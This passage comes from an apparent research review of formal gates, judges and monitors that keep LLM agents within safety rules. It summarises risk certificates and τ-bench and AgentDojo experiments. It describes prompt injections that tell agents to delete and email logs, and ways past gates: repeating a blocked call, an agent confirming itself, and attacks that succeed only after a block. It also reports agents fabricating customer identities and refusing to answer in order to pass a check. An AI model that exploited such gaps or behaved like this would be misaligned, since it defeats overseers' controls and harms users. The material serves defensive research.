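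Robust value iteration repeats the recursion for V, but for each pair it uses the most harmful probabilities within the radius. These are easy to find by moving up to β/2 of the probability from the safest next states to the most dangerous ones. For the archive tool with 10,000 clean results, robust value iteration assigns each call a 2% chance of erasing a file. If the gate lets the assistant archive ten files in a run, the bound for the run is about 19%. To get the bound under 5%, the engineer would need about 158,000 observations or a gate that forbids archiving in that state.

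The method is this cautious partly because its confidence radius is poorly suited to rare events. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence would need only about 1,500 clean results to bring the bound for the ten calls under 5%, so a different confidence set could probably permit more actions from the same logs.

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, the value that robust iteration computes for T steps is an upper bound on the probability of harm within T calls, for every starting state and every model behind the gate. The proof is by induction on the number of remaining calls. In a typical certificate, such as "at most 5% risk with 95% confidence", the first percentage allows harm in up to one run in 20, and the second leaves a 5% chance that the logs were unrepresentative and the bound is wrong.

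An engineer can use the same logs to choose the gate and to certify it, because the confidence sets do not depend on the gate. A gate that permits only HALT always qualifies. To find a more useful one, Baheri and Wei's algorithm starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the bound meets the budget. It gives priority to actions whose removal greatly reduces the risk and which a normal run seldom needs. The certificate remains valid when the company switches to another language model, as long as the tools, permissions, predicates and definition of harm stay the same.

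### Tests on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid where they knew the true probabilities. The agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one within 16 moves, and 16% of moves slip. An unsafe block of nine cells lies in the middle, and without a gate, the worst policy almost always ends up there. They generated 100 datasets of 2,500 episodes each and another 100 of 12,000 each, and built a gate with a risk budget of 10% from each dataset. In all 200 cases, the true worst-case risk was within both the certificate and the budget.

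The certificates were far above the true worst-case risks. They averaged 0.076 for the smaller datasets and 0.074 for the larger ones, while the true risks averaged 0.002 and 0.008. This caution restricts the agent. One gate built from 12,000 episodes forbade 50.5% of the state–action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used all the data instead of discarding the surplus. More data lowered the certificate for the same gate, from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000.

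The second environment is a simulated file system in which the agent has to change a production file after getting confirmation. There are two routes to harm. The agent can give itself write access in production before it has confirmation and then write or delete, or it can delete something elsewhere and then send a message. A scripted agent that never took either route produced 4,000 episodes of logs, so the logs contain no harm. Baheri and Wei built five gates from them and tested each against an adversarial policy, with these averages over 200 repetitions:

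| Gate | Certified risk | Actual risk with an adversary | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust bound | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Forbid pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Treat estimated probabilities as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certify only the agent that produced the logs | 0.00, for that agent | 1.00 | 0% |

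The gate that treats the estimates as exact assigns zero probability to any hazard missing from the logs. It certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and the adversary caused harm every time. The certificate for the scripted agent failed in the same way once a different agent took over. The robust method assumes that an untried action could lead to any next state on the engineer's list, so it blocked the two routes even though neither appeared in the logs. Its certificate of 0.00 suggests that the permitted actions left practically no route to harm. In that case the result depends mainly on the lists of possible next states, as in an exhaustive search, and much less on the estimated probabilities.

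The same gate then ran with seven agents: the scripted one and three small Qwen2.5 language models, each at two randomness settings. Each agent ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of those the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The gate refused forbidden calls and ended the episode after the fourth refusal in a row. Without the gate, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7% across agents. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, so the average rate across agents is at most 0.29% with 95% confidence. The bound for any single agent is weaker, at 2%, because it rests on only 150 episodes.

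The gate's effect on the agents' work varied by model. Without the gate, the hidden instruction succeeded in 31 of 39 attempts against the 7-billion-parameter model. The gate stopped all of them, and the model's task completion rate stayed at 55.3%. At the less random setting, the gate raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the model tended to change permissions too early and, when refused, went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, at the same setting, began every episode with a forbidden call and never completed a task.

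These tests support the theorem and its implementation. They provide little evidence about whether the assumptions hold in a real office, because Baheri and Wei designed both environments and chose predicates that fit them.

### When the predicates leave out some history

Suppose the archive tool keeps a backup of every file until its storage is full, and no predicate records how much space is left. The first and the fiftieth archive call then start from the same state but have different risks. This violates the Markov assumption, and a probability estimated from the logs averages the two situations.

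Baheri and Wei prove how much such hidden dependence can matter. Let η be the largest distance between the next-state probabilities after any two histories that look the same to the predicates. Widening the confidence radius by η restores a valid bound, which exceeds the original by at most

Tη/2.

An η of 0.02 means that history shifts one percentage point of probability from one result to another. Over 10 steps this can add up to 10 percentage points, twice the 5% budget in the file-system test. Even if the original certificate were zero, η would have to be 0.01 or less to guarantee staying within the budget. The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual error depends on the gate. If the gate has closed every route to harm, a change in probabilities adds nothing, but if the gate permits an action because harm has been rare, the certificate may be wrong by the full amount.

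They also tested the assumption on the logs. For each state-action pair with enough data, they checked whether the next state still depends on the state before the current one. They found no dependence in any of the 160 pairs they could test on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the predicate that records confirmation, the test found dependence in 4 of 7 pairs, so it can detect a serious omission.

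The test would probably miss a small dependence. The largest difference between contexts in the file system was 0.08, and shuffling the data showed that chance alone can produce differences of up to about 0.20. A dependence of 0.02 would be indistinguishable from chance, although it could exceed the whole risk budget. The test also looks back only one state. When Baheri and Wei added the previous action to the comparison, no pair on the grid had enough data to test. They conclude that the test can refute a set of predicates but never certify one. An engineer therefore has to justify a small η mostly from knowledge of the tools, for example by reading the archive program's code.

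### Models of one particular agent

The worst-case bound may be much higher than the risk from the agent an office uses. Three other projects use traces to learn how agents behave in practice. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, learns a Markov chain whose transition probabilities include the agent's choices. While the agent runs, the tool looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the tool either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

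Under one rule, a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. Each step leading to a violation is harmless on its own. The state records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. The chain gives an estimate of how often the robot gets from each combination to the one that violates the rule.

*ProbGuard* proves that if the traces visit each state often enough, this estimate differs from the true probability by at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate that their driving scenarios need 185 to 1,016 traces each and their household tasks 530 to about 100,000. They used 30 traces for each, so none of the models they tested has this guarantee. They acknowledge this and present the tests as a check of practical usefulness. The lower numbers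 for driving also come from a method that gives unobserved transitions a probability of zero, the assumption that failed in the file-system test above.

The household tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to control a simulated robot:

| Response when the probability of staying safe is below θ | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 41% | 59% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29% | 49% |
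| Stop | 0.5 | 21% | 41% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5% | 20% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 3% | 10% |
| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14% | 48% |

An agent that is unsafe in 41% of its runs has, on average, only a 59% chance of staying safe when it starts. Stopping it whenever the estimate is below 90% therefore ends many runs that would have stayed safe. The warning balanced safety and task completion better, leaving about a third as many unsafe runs and four fifths as many completed tasks as before. But Wang and colleagues learned the chain from an agent that received no warnings. Even with enough traces, the theorem would apply only to the agent without warnings, because warnings in the prompt change how it behaves.

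*ProbGuard* also reports tests of its tool in seven scenarios with Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. The tool gave a warning before the violation in all seven. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe traces, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, required θ = 0.7, and at that threshold the false-alarm rate was 100%.

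*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a tool that updates a Markov decision process while the agent works and passes it to the model checker Storm. In the paper's example, a software repair agent searches the code base after 75% of its hypotheses and looks for similar calls after the other 25%. Storm then computes quantities such as the highest probability of a successful fix. A developer must define the states by hand. The paper shows how to connect the tool to the repair agent but reports no accuracy measurements or error bounds.

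In *TriCEGAR* (2026), Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues try to remove the manual step. Their tool learns a decision tree from logs, with tests such as "has the agent written any files?", and treats each leaf as a state. It picks the tests that best predict which tool the agent will call next. These may not be good predicates for a risk bound, which needs facts that determine what happens after the call. A full disk, for example, may not affect which tool the agent chooses but still strongly affect the result. Koohestani and colleagues plan to split states further when the model checker finds a violation that no recorded trace supports, but the prototype doesn't do this yet.

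The tool computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all choices of tools. Both values describe the best case, although Koohestani and colleagues call them conservative risk indicators. A high value for the lowest probability of failure justifies an alarm, but with a low value the agent may still choose badly and fail. Baheri and Wei compute the worst case, the highest probability of harm, which a safety certificate requires.

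The prototype also leaves transitions that do not occur in the logs out of its learned model. Its main practical use so far is to flag runs to which that model assigns low probability. In a test with 1,000 ordinary traces of file operations and 1,000 with artificial anomalies, it detected unusual trace lengths and unusual ratios of reading to writing, but the ratio check raised many false alarms, and the paper gives no rates.

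| Method | Quantity | Applies to | Error bound | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei | highest probability of harm in T calls | any model behind the gate | yes | 200 grid datasets, 1,050 file-system episodes |
| *ProbGuard* | probability of staying safe from the current state | the agent that produced the traces | proved, but the tests used too few traces | seven driving scenarios, household tasks |
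| Koohestani | highest probability of success, expected number of cycles | the observed agent and its tools | none | one integration, no measurements |
| Koohestani and colleagues | highest probability of success, lowest of failure | choices of tools seen in the logs | none | 2,000 artificial traces |

All four methods depend on the Markov assumption. *ProbGuard* requires a stronger version than Baheri and Wei do, because its states must also capture everything that influences the agent's next choice, which a few predicates can hardly do.

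### A fallible judge for R4

R4, the ban on sending personal data to unapproved recipients, depends on a fallible judge. If the judge's answer is used as one of the predicates, the methods above bound the probability of a violation that the judge recognises, but not of one that it misses.

Ray proves a bound on those misses with the same kind of calibration that Mootz and colleagues use for learned filters. The judge gives risk scores to n examples of real violations, and the gate blocks any action that scores at least as high as the k-th smallest of them. For a run of at most H steps and a target risk δ,

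k = (n + 1) · δ/H, rounded down.

This works because a new violation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls below the k-th smallest score with probability at most k/(n + 1). Each step then has a risk of at most δ/H, so the risk over a run of H steps is at most δ. As with the learned filters, the bound holds even if the judge is poor, but only if the violations that occur in use resemble the examples.

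Splitting the risk over the steps means the method needs more data. With a target of 5% and 20 steps, each step may miss only 0.25% of violations, so the engineer needs 399 examples of violations for k to be at least 1. With fewer, k is 0 and the gate has to block everything. This is because even the strictest threshold that the data can provide, the lowest of the n scores, may miss a new violation with probability 1/(n + 1), which is then above 0.25%. The certificate is still valid, but the assistant can't send any message that needs the judge's approval.

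This happened in Ray's own tests. Twenty-three judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, each treated as a single step. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant. At a target of 5%, all 23 gates blocked everything because of the condition on 1/(n + 1) and the way Ray split the data. Using all 35 violations would have given 1/36, or 2.8%, which is low enough. But Ray calibrated on one half and tested on the other, and a half contains only 17 or 18 violations, which gives 5.6% or 5.3%. One or two more violations in each half would have produced a real threshold, so the block at 5% is a result of the dataset's size and is not evidence about the quality of the judges.

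A threshold that doesn't block everything can still be of little use. At a target miss rate of 10%, the halves were just large enough to use their lowest-scoring violation as the threshold. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the gate missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. At a 20% target it missed 13.8%, and the upper confidence limit of 26.4% was above the target. Ray tested each judge at four targets, for 92 combinations in all. In 24 of them the gate blocked everything, and in 26 the upper limit on the miss rate stayed within the target. In the remaining 42, the miss rate was within the target but its upper limit was above it.

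A common measure of a judge's quality is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case; guessing would give 50%. The 23 judges ranged from 66% to 86%, and larger models were not consistently better. They saw only the instructions, without the situation in which an agent would receive them. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a model with 7 billion parameters scored much higher, 98%, at recognising emails that break a rule like R4. A judge for personal data might therefore work well enough in the office, but 60 examples, only some of which concern this rule, are too few to rely on.

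The source of an instruction can matter as much as its wording. Ray showed each judge two versions of each of 123 tool calls, differing only in whether the instruction for the call came from the user or from a tool's output, which makes the call unauthorised. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs, while a 3-billion-parameter model gave both versions the same score in 108. If a judge's score doesn't vary with the source of an instruction, no threshold on that score can enforce a rule that depends on the source.

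The engineer needs less data when calibrating on whole runs. Ray proves a version of the bound that counts a run as a failure if the gate allows at least one violation. The bound then applies directly to the run, with no division by H. Nineteen recorded runs can be enough for a target of 5%, even if each has 20 steps. But entire recorded runs then have to resemble entire runs in deployment. Runs recorded without a gate may not, because a blocked call changes what the agent does next.

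In both versions, the guaranteed risk is an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 violations and a target of 5% for a single step, the expected miss rate is 5%, but about one calibration in seven gives a threshold that misses more than 10% of violations. An office that calibrates once can't tell whether it was unlucky. Baheri and Wei's theorem instead limits how often the logs can lead to a wrong bound.

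Either version also fails if someone rewrites messages to lower the judge's score, because such violations no longer resemble the examples.

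## Experiments with live agents behind a gate

A soundness proof holds whatever an agent does after a refusal, but whether the agent finishes its task depends on how it responds. In Baheri and Wei's small sandbox trials, agents sometimes went back for the approval they had skipped and sometimes repeated the forbidden call until they ran out of turns. Two larger experiments gave seemingly contradictory results about which response is typical. In one, agents behind a gate never broke a rule and completed more tasks than before. In the other, a verifier caught as many as 94% of forbidden actions, but the agents completed hardly any tasks safely.

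Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). A second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database, and it completes a task if the database ends up in the correct state. An agent can complete a task and still violate the policy, for example by opening an order before checking the customer's identity. The safe success rate is therefore more informative than plain success, because it counts only tasks completed without a violation.

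### A solver that checks every call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a gate whose rules can refer to earlier calls, their outputs and the current contents of the database. In its language, R1 (no deletion without approval) would read:

`Before(delete(file = f1), True, approve(file = f2), f1 == f2)`

The agent must call the approval tool for a file before deleting it. `True` means the rule applies to every file. One of the shop's rules requires the agent to look up a customer by email address before opening an order, and that customer must own the order. Checking ownership takes a database query, which the tool's developer supplies as a read-only function.

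Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas. When the model proposes a call, the solver Z3 checks whether the trace including that call has at least one continuation that obeys every rule, which is the same criterion Bauer and colleagues' monitor uses. Agent-C allows the call if Z3 finds such a continuation, and discards it if Z3 finds none or gives no answer within two minutes.

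Agent-C can express R3 (every payment is eventually confirmed) with an `After` rule, but the solver never blocks a payment, because the confirmation may still arrive. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C checks the trace again with an end marker that rules out further calls. If a confirmation is still missing, the run ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally obeys the rules, but the proof does not cover runs that end in an error state.

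After discarding a call, Agent-C makes the model try again. With open-weight models it controls the text generation directly, so it can delete everything back to the tool's name and sample something else. Companies with closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C requests a whole new response from those models. If a set number of attempts fails, it substitutes a call named `emit_error`, which changes nothing but gives the model a message about the failure at the next step. The published procedure for closed models repeats the same prompt, and Claude ran with its randomness set to zero. Many retries therefore probably returned the same call, and much of any improvement may have come from the error message.

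### What 100% conformance measures

Kamath and colleagues added 34 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as the details of somebody else's order. Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that obeyed the policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Without the gate, both models obeyed the policy in about 86% of runs on the ordinary tasks, but on the 34 added tasks GPT-5 obeyed it in 75% and Claude in only 35%. Claude carried out the customer's forbidden goal in 7 of the added tasks without the gate, and neither model did so in any of them with it.

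The 100% follows from how the gate works, because the evaluation checked finished traces against the same encoded rules that the gate had enforced. A lower figure would have indicated a bug. The result doesn't show that these rules capture the written policy, and in two places they look weaker. The policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the published formula accepts any payment identifier that contains "gift_card". Where the policy requires the customer's confirmation, the rule checks for a call to a tool named `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls itself. An agent that calls it without asking the customer satisfies the rule, as in the STAC run from the first section.

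The informative result is what Kamath and colleagues call utility, which is the safe success rate on the ordinary tasks:

| Agent and domain | No gate | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 17.0% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5, shop | 71.0% | – | – | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | – | – | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% | – | – | 80.5% |
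| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | – | – | 43.5% |

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is a framework in which each rule consists of a triggering event, conditions and a response. DynaGuard is a language model with 8 billion parameters that reads the policy in English and judges each call. With Qwen3-32B in the shop, 84% of runs obeyed the policy under AgentSpec, 77% under DynaGuard and 38% without a gate. According to Kamath and colleagues, AgentSpec failed to enforce the limits on cancelling flights, and its rules cannot refer to the state of the tools. DynaGuard let agents open orders without authenticating the customer. In the shop, agents also completed fewer tasks safely under DynaGuard than without a gate, presumably because it blocked calls that the policy allows. The developers of Agent-C wrote the AgentSpec rules and ran these comparisons, using only Qwen3 models. Even so,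 AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B.

For the two closed models, the gate raised safe success by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points, and the smallest gain is about as large as its margin of error. Safe success counts only tasks completed without a violation, so some of the improvement may come from agents that would have finished the task anyway and now authenticate the customer first. That change is useful, but it doesn't show that the gate helped agents finish more tasks.

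### A language model as verifier

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran 2,970 episodes on τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared three designs. In the simplest, the model calls tools directly. In the other two, the same model also plays a planner and a verifier, which approves or rejects each proposed action. One of these designs adds the policy's rules to the verifier's prompt. The table compares it with the simplest design:

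| Agent and domain | Completed, no verifier | Safely completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier with rules | Safely completed, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The highest safe success rate across all twelve combinations of model, domain and design was 5.3%, even though the verifier reportedly stopped up to 94% of violations. The paper's introduction and conclusion describe this as 94% of episodes, but the section that calculates the figure defines it as the probability that the verifier intercepts a non-compliant proposal. The value there is 94.1%, for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop domain. The figure therefore counts proposed actions, so blocking the same forbidden call three times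 in one episode counts as three interceptions.

After three rejections in one turn, the system carries out the last proposal anyway. This makes the gate unsound, because an agent can get any action through by proposing it repeatedly. The override seems to explain little of the low safe success rates, since only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier triggered it. When Sah and colleagues counted those 28 as failures, the total number of completed tasks fell by one.

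The type of violation explains more. In 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop episodes, an audit script found that the agent had made up data or used an identifier it had never retrieved. In one episode without a verifier, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the search and gave the agent access to an account. A verifier would probably have allowed this, because it was prompted to always approve customer searches, which are the first step in checking an identity. The verifier also kept no record of the run between turns. The paper's breakdown of recovery after safety rejections lists only three cases for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, so the 94.1% can hardly refer to the violations that the audit counted.

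Safe success was just as low without a verifier, between 0% and 2.6%, which default acceptance and verifier errors also can't explain. These models broke the audit's rules in almost every task they completed. The two studies also applied different rules. Agent-C's authentication rule requires that the email address belong to the order's owner, but not that the customer supplied it. An agent that guessed the address correctly would pass that rule but fail the audit. Sah and colleagues propose, but did not test, a gate that rejects any identifier that no tool has returned earlier in the session. A gate can enforce this rule because it is a safety property with an exact predicate, but the gate would also need to accept identifiers that the customer supplies.

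The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens and made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the simplest design. Agent-C, by comparison, took 44% longer per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B. Rejections alone had little effect on the completion rate, which was 21.3% in episodes with no errors or rejections and 18.7% in episodes with only rejections. The rate fell to 7.7% in episodes with both rejections and tool errors.

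There is reason to be cautious about the absolute numbers, because GPT-OSS-20B's results varied widely under the same 15-turn limit. It completed 3.2% of shop tasks in a separate series of runs and about 21% in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the simulated customer, but a sevenfold difference suggests that something else changed too.

### Gates that raise plain task success

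Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that a gate can raise plain task success on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Some of the tools carry out any well-formed request, so the cancellation tool will cancel a booking even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. The agent may then tell the customer that everything went well, and the operator has no reason to try again.

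The gate consists of four short functions that read the database before a change takes effect. They block cancellations that the policy doesn't allow, baggage updates with the wrong price, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent hasn't read. When the gate blocks a change, it returns the reason to the agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the gate raised success from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. In a repeat with 750 new runs, the gain was almost the same, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all five attempts also rose, from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

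Most of the gain came from tasks in which the gate blocked something. On those 26 of the 50 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose by five points, which chance could explain. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The function reads the booking directly, so the lie doesn't affect it, and agents behind the gate handled the task correctly in all 16 runs. Without the gate, they did so in at most 1 of 16.

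The functions varied in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. All 161 calls blocked by the cancellation function were wrong, but only 2 of the 42 blocked by the baggage function were. A deterministic gate also applies a rule every time when the rule is badly encoded. In a test with a fifth function added, removing the cancellation function lowered success, while removing any one of the others raised it.

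In the shop, a similar gate made no clear difference, as 40 of 64 runs succeeded without it and 37 with it. The shop's tools already refuse most forbidden changes and return an error that the agent can respond to. Agent-C improved results in the same kind of shop, but on a measure that also penalises actions that leave the database unchanged, such as opening an order without authentication. An engineer who controls the tools can therefore build rules about forbidden changes into them and keep the gate for rules about the order of calls.

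Blocking a call doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers. In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept triggering the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gate's functions for the same 50 tasks they used to evaluate them. They did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. Unlike Agent-C, their gate allows a call if one of the gate's functions crashes. This avoids false blocks, but a programming error can let a violation through.

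### Warnings, terminated runs and training

A gate's designer also has to decide what happens after a block. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, compared two responses using rules in a version of first-order temporal logic. Their tasks follow twelve patterns common in agents' work. In one, the agent fetches a list of numbers, applies one tool to the even ones and another to the odd ones, and adds up the results. The tools do simple arithmetic, so a program can generate the correct trace and derive the rules from it. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies:

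C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Rules about the order and number of calls carry about 73% of the weight. Under "block and warn", the agent gets a warning and continues. Under "block, then terminate", the run ends after three violations of the same rule. Each figure is an average over 360 runs:

| Model | No gate | Block and warn | Block, then terminate |
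|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn helped five of the seven models. The two it didn't help had the highest scores without a gate, so they had the least room to improve. Termination gave the lowest score for three models (the paper's text gives four, which doesn't match its figures). The difference was clearest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which could usually correct its mistakes when it was allowed to continue, but couldn't once the run was terminated. A terminated run also misses all its remaining steps.

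Blocking didn't bring the score to 1 because many of the rules require the agent to make certain calls, and a gate can't make them for it. Block and warn is also unsound, because it deliberately lets a blocked call through if the agent's next call is an exact copy, treating the repeat as an intentional override. Agents rarely did this in the tests. An office could not use such an exception for R1, because an assistant that had read a malicious email could get a blocked call through by repeating it.

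Models often reached correct answers through incorrect procedures. Without a gate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Elkoussy and Perez say that models often took shortcuts, such as making calls in parallel that should have been made in sequence. This is harmless with arithmetic tools, but an office agent that did the same could request approval and delete the file in a single step.

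The score can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on 300 simpler tasks. Half the reward was the compliance score, a quarter depended on the answer and a quarter on similarity to the correct trace. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two patterns left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. Because the reward mixed three signals, the improvement can't be credited to the compliance score alone. Such training makes violations less frequent but doesn't rule them out, so for R1 it would complement a gate by reducing how often the gate has to intervene.

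In a separate test with questions about program code, a rule required every name in the final answer to appear in some tool's output. The rule resembles the identifier check that Sah and colleagues propose. Telling the models to answer only from retrieved evidence raised the share of runs that satisfied the rule, but mostly because the models refused to answer more often, and a refusal contains no names that could break the rule.

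### Attacks that succeed only behind the gate

The experiments so far mostly compare averages. Ray also matched individual episodes with and without a gate, which shows whether blocking can cause harm as well as prevent it. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, worked on AgentDojo's banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading text that contained planted instructions. Before each tool call, another language model scored its risk, and the gate dropped calls that scored above a threshold. Each condition had 949 episodes:

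| Gate's judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The drop from 45 attacks to 4 is weak evidence that the smaller judge can tell harmful calls from harmless ones. A gate that blocked the same share of calls at random in each group of tasks would let through about 14 of the 45 attacks if each needed one call, and about 5 if each needed two. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded without a gate, but the smaller judge blocked 85% of the calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. With the larger judge, the reduction from 45 to 30 was not statistically significant across the groups of tasks.

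Ray then reran the 389 episodes from the groups in which attacks could succeed, and compared each one with and without the gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate to blocked calls, which send the agent down a different path where it may encounter or follow another planted instruction. Chance probably accounts for some of these cases too, because the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 between the two experiments even though the settings were the same. Comparing two ungated runs in the same way would show how many differences arise without any blocking.

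Even unlimited data from ungated runs would not be enough to predict such effects. Ray proves this with two systems, A and B, in which an agent makes two proposals. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so its scores don't distinguish violations from harmless proposals. The first proposal is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows it, the second is harmless in both systems. If the gate blocks it, the second is still harmless in A but is a violation with probability p in B.

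Ungated runs of A and B look exactly the same, because the systems differ only after a block. Suppose the office will accept no risk at all. The gate then has to block the first proposal in both systems. In A it can allow the second, but in B it has to block that one as well. The expected number of harmless proposals that it blocks is

- in A: 1 − q
- in B: (1 − q) + (1 − p).

If q is 10% and p is 50%, this gives 0.9 for A and 1.4 for B. The choice of gate also affects safety. A gate that blocks only the first proposal eliminates the risk in A, but in B it raises the risk from 10% to 50%. A real agent might behave like B by pasting a confidential file's contents into a message after the gate blocks it from forwarding the file.

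Replaying a monitor over recorded traces can show which calls it would have stopped, but not what the agent would have done next. This limitation doesn't affect the soundness of an exact gate, but it matters for estimating how much useful work the gate prevents and how much harm could result from actions that its rules don't cover or its judge may miss.

### Older and newer models

None of these experiments used the leading models of December 2026. The most capable agents tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 series. The open models ranged from systems with a few billion parameters to Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which were much closer to the leading models when they came out. The most discouraging results, reported by Sah and colleagues and by Ray, come from small models that completed less than a third of their tasks even without a gate.

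The gate of Reddy and colleagues blocked at least one call in 83 of 250 runs with GPT-4o-mini and in 43 of 250 with the stronger GPT-5.2. On the tasks where the gate intervened, the success rate was 33.1% with GPT-4o-mini and 66.7% with GPT-5.2, though these were partly different tasks. Newer models therefore probably attempt fewer violations and recover from refusals more often. But a more capable agent may be better at finding a route that the rules don't cover, and these benchmarks barely test for that. An office that switches to a new model has to measure the safe success rate again with the gate in place.

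## Monitors run on recorded trajectories

Experiments with live agents are slow and expensive, and every change to a rule requires new runs. With recorded runs, a monitor can recheck the same data under any number of rules without calling a language model. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recordings from three public benchmarks. Their monitor flagged about 70% of the attacks, but also 29% of the harmless runs. It relied mostly on recognising risky types of action, because the recordings contained little of the history that the rules refer to.

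### The recordings

*AgentDojo* (2024) presents a benchmark of 97 tasks and 629 security tests with planted instructions. Its developers also published about 36,700 recorded runs. The main analysis uses the runs of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with no defence in place. They include 123 harmless runs and 6,680 attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in 1,931 of the attacked runs.

STAC has 483 attack chains, each a series of calls that look harmless individually, followed by a harmful final call. It has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure how often a monitor raises false alarms. The third benchmark, *R-Judge* (2024), contains agent records that trained annotators labelled as safe or unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues used 571 of them, 301 unsafe and 270 safe.

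### From tool calls to events

Kekatos and colleagues write their rules in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), the extension with data and time limits from the first section. If an approval is valid for 24 hours, R1 (no deletion without approval) becomes:

G ∀x (delete(x) → O[0, 24 h] approved(x)).

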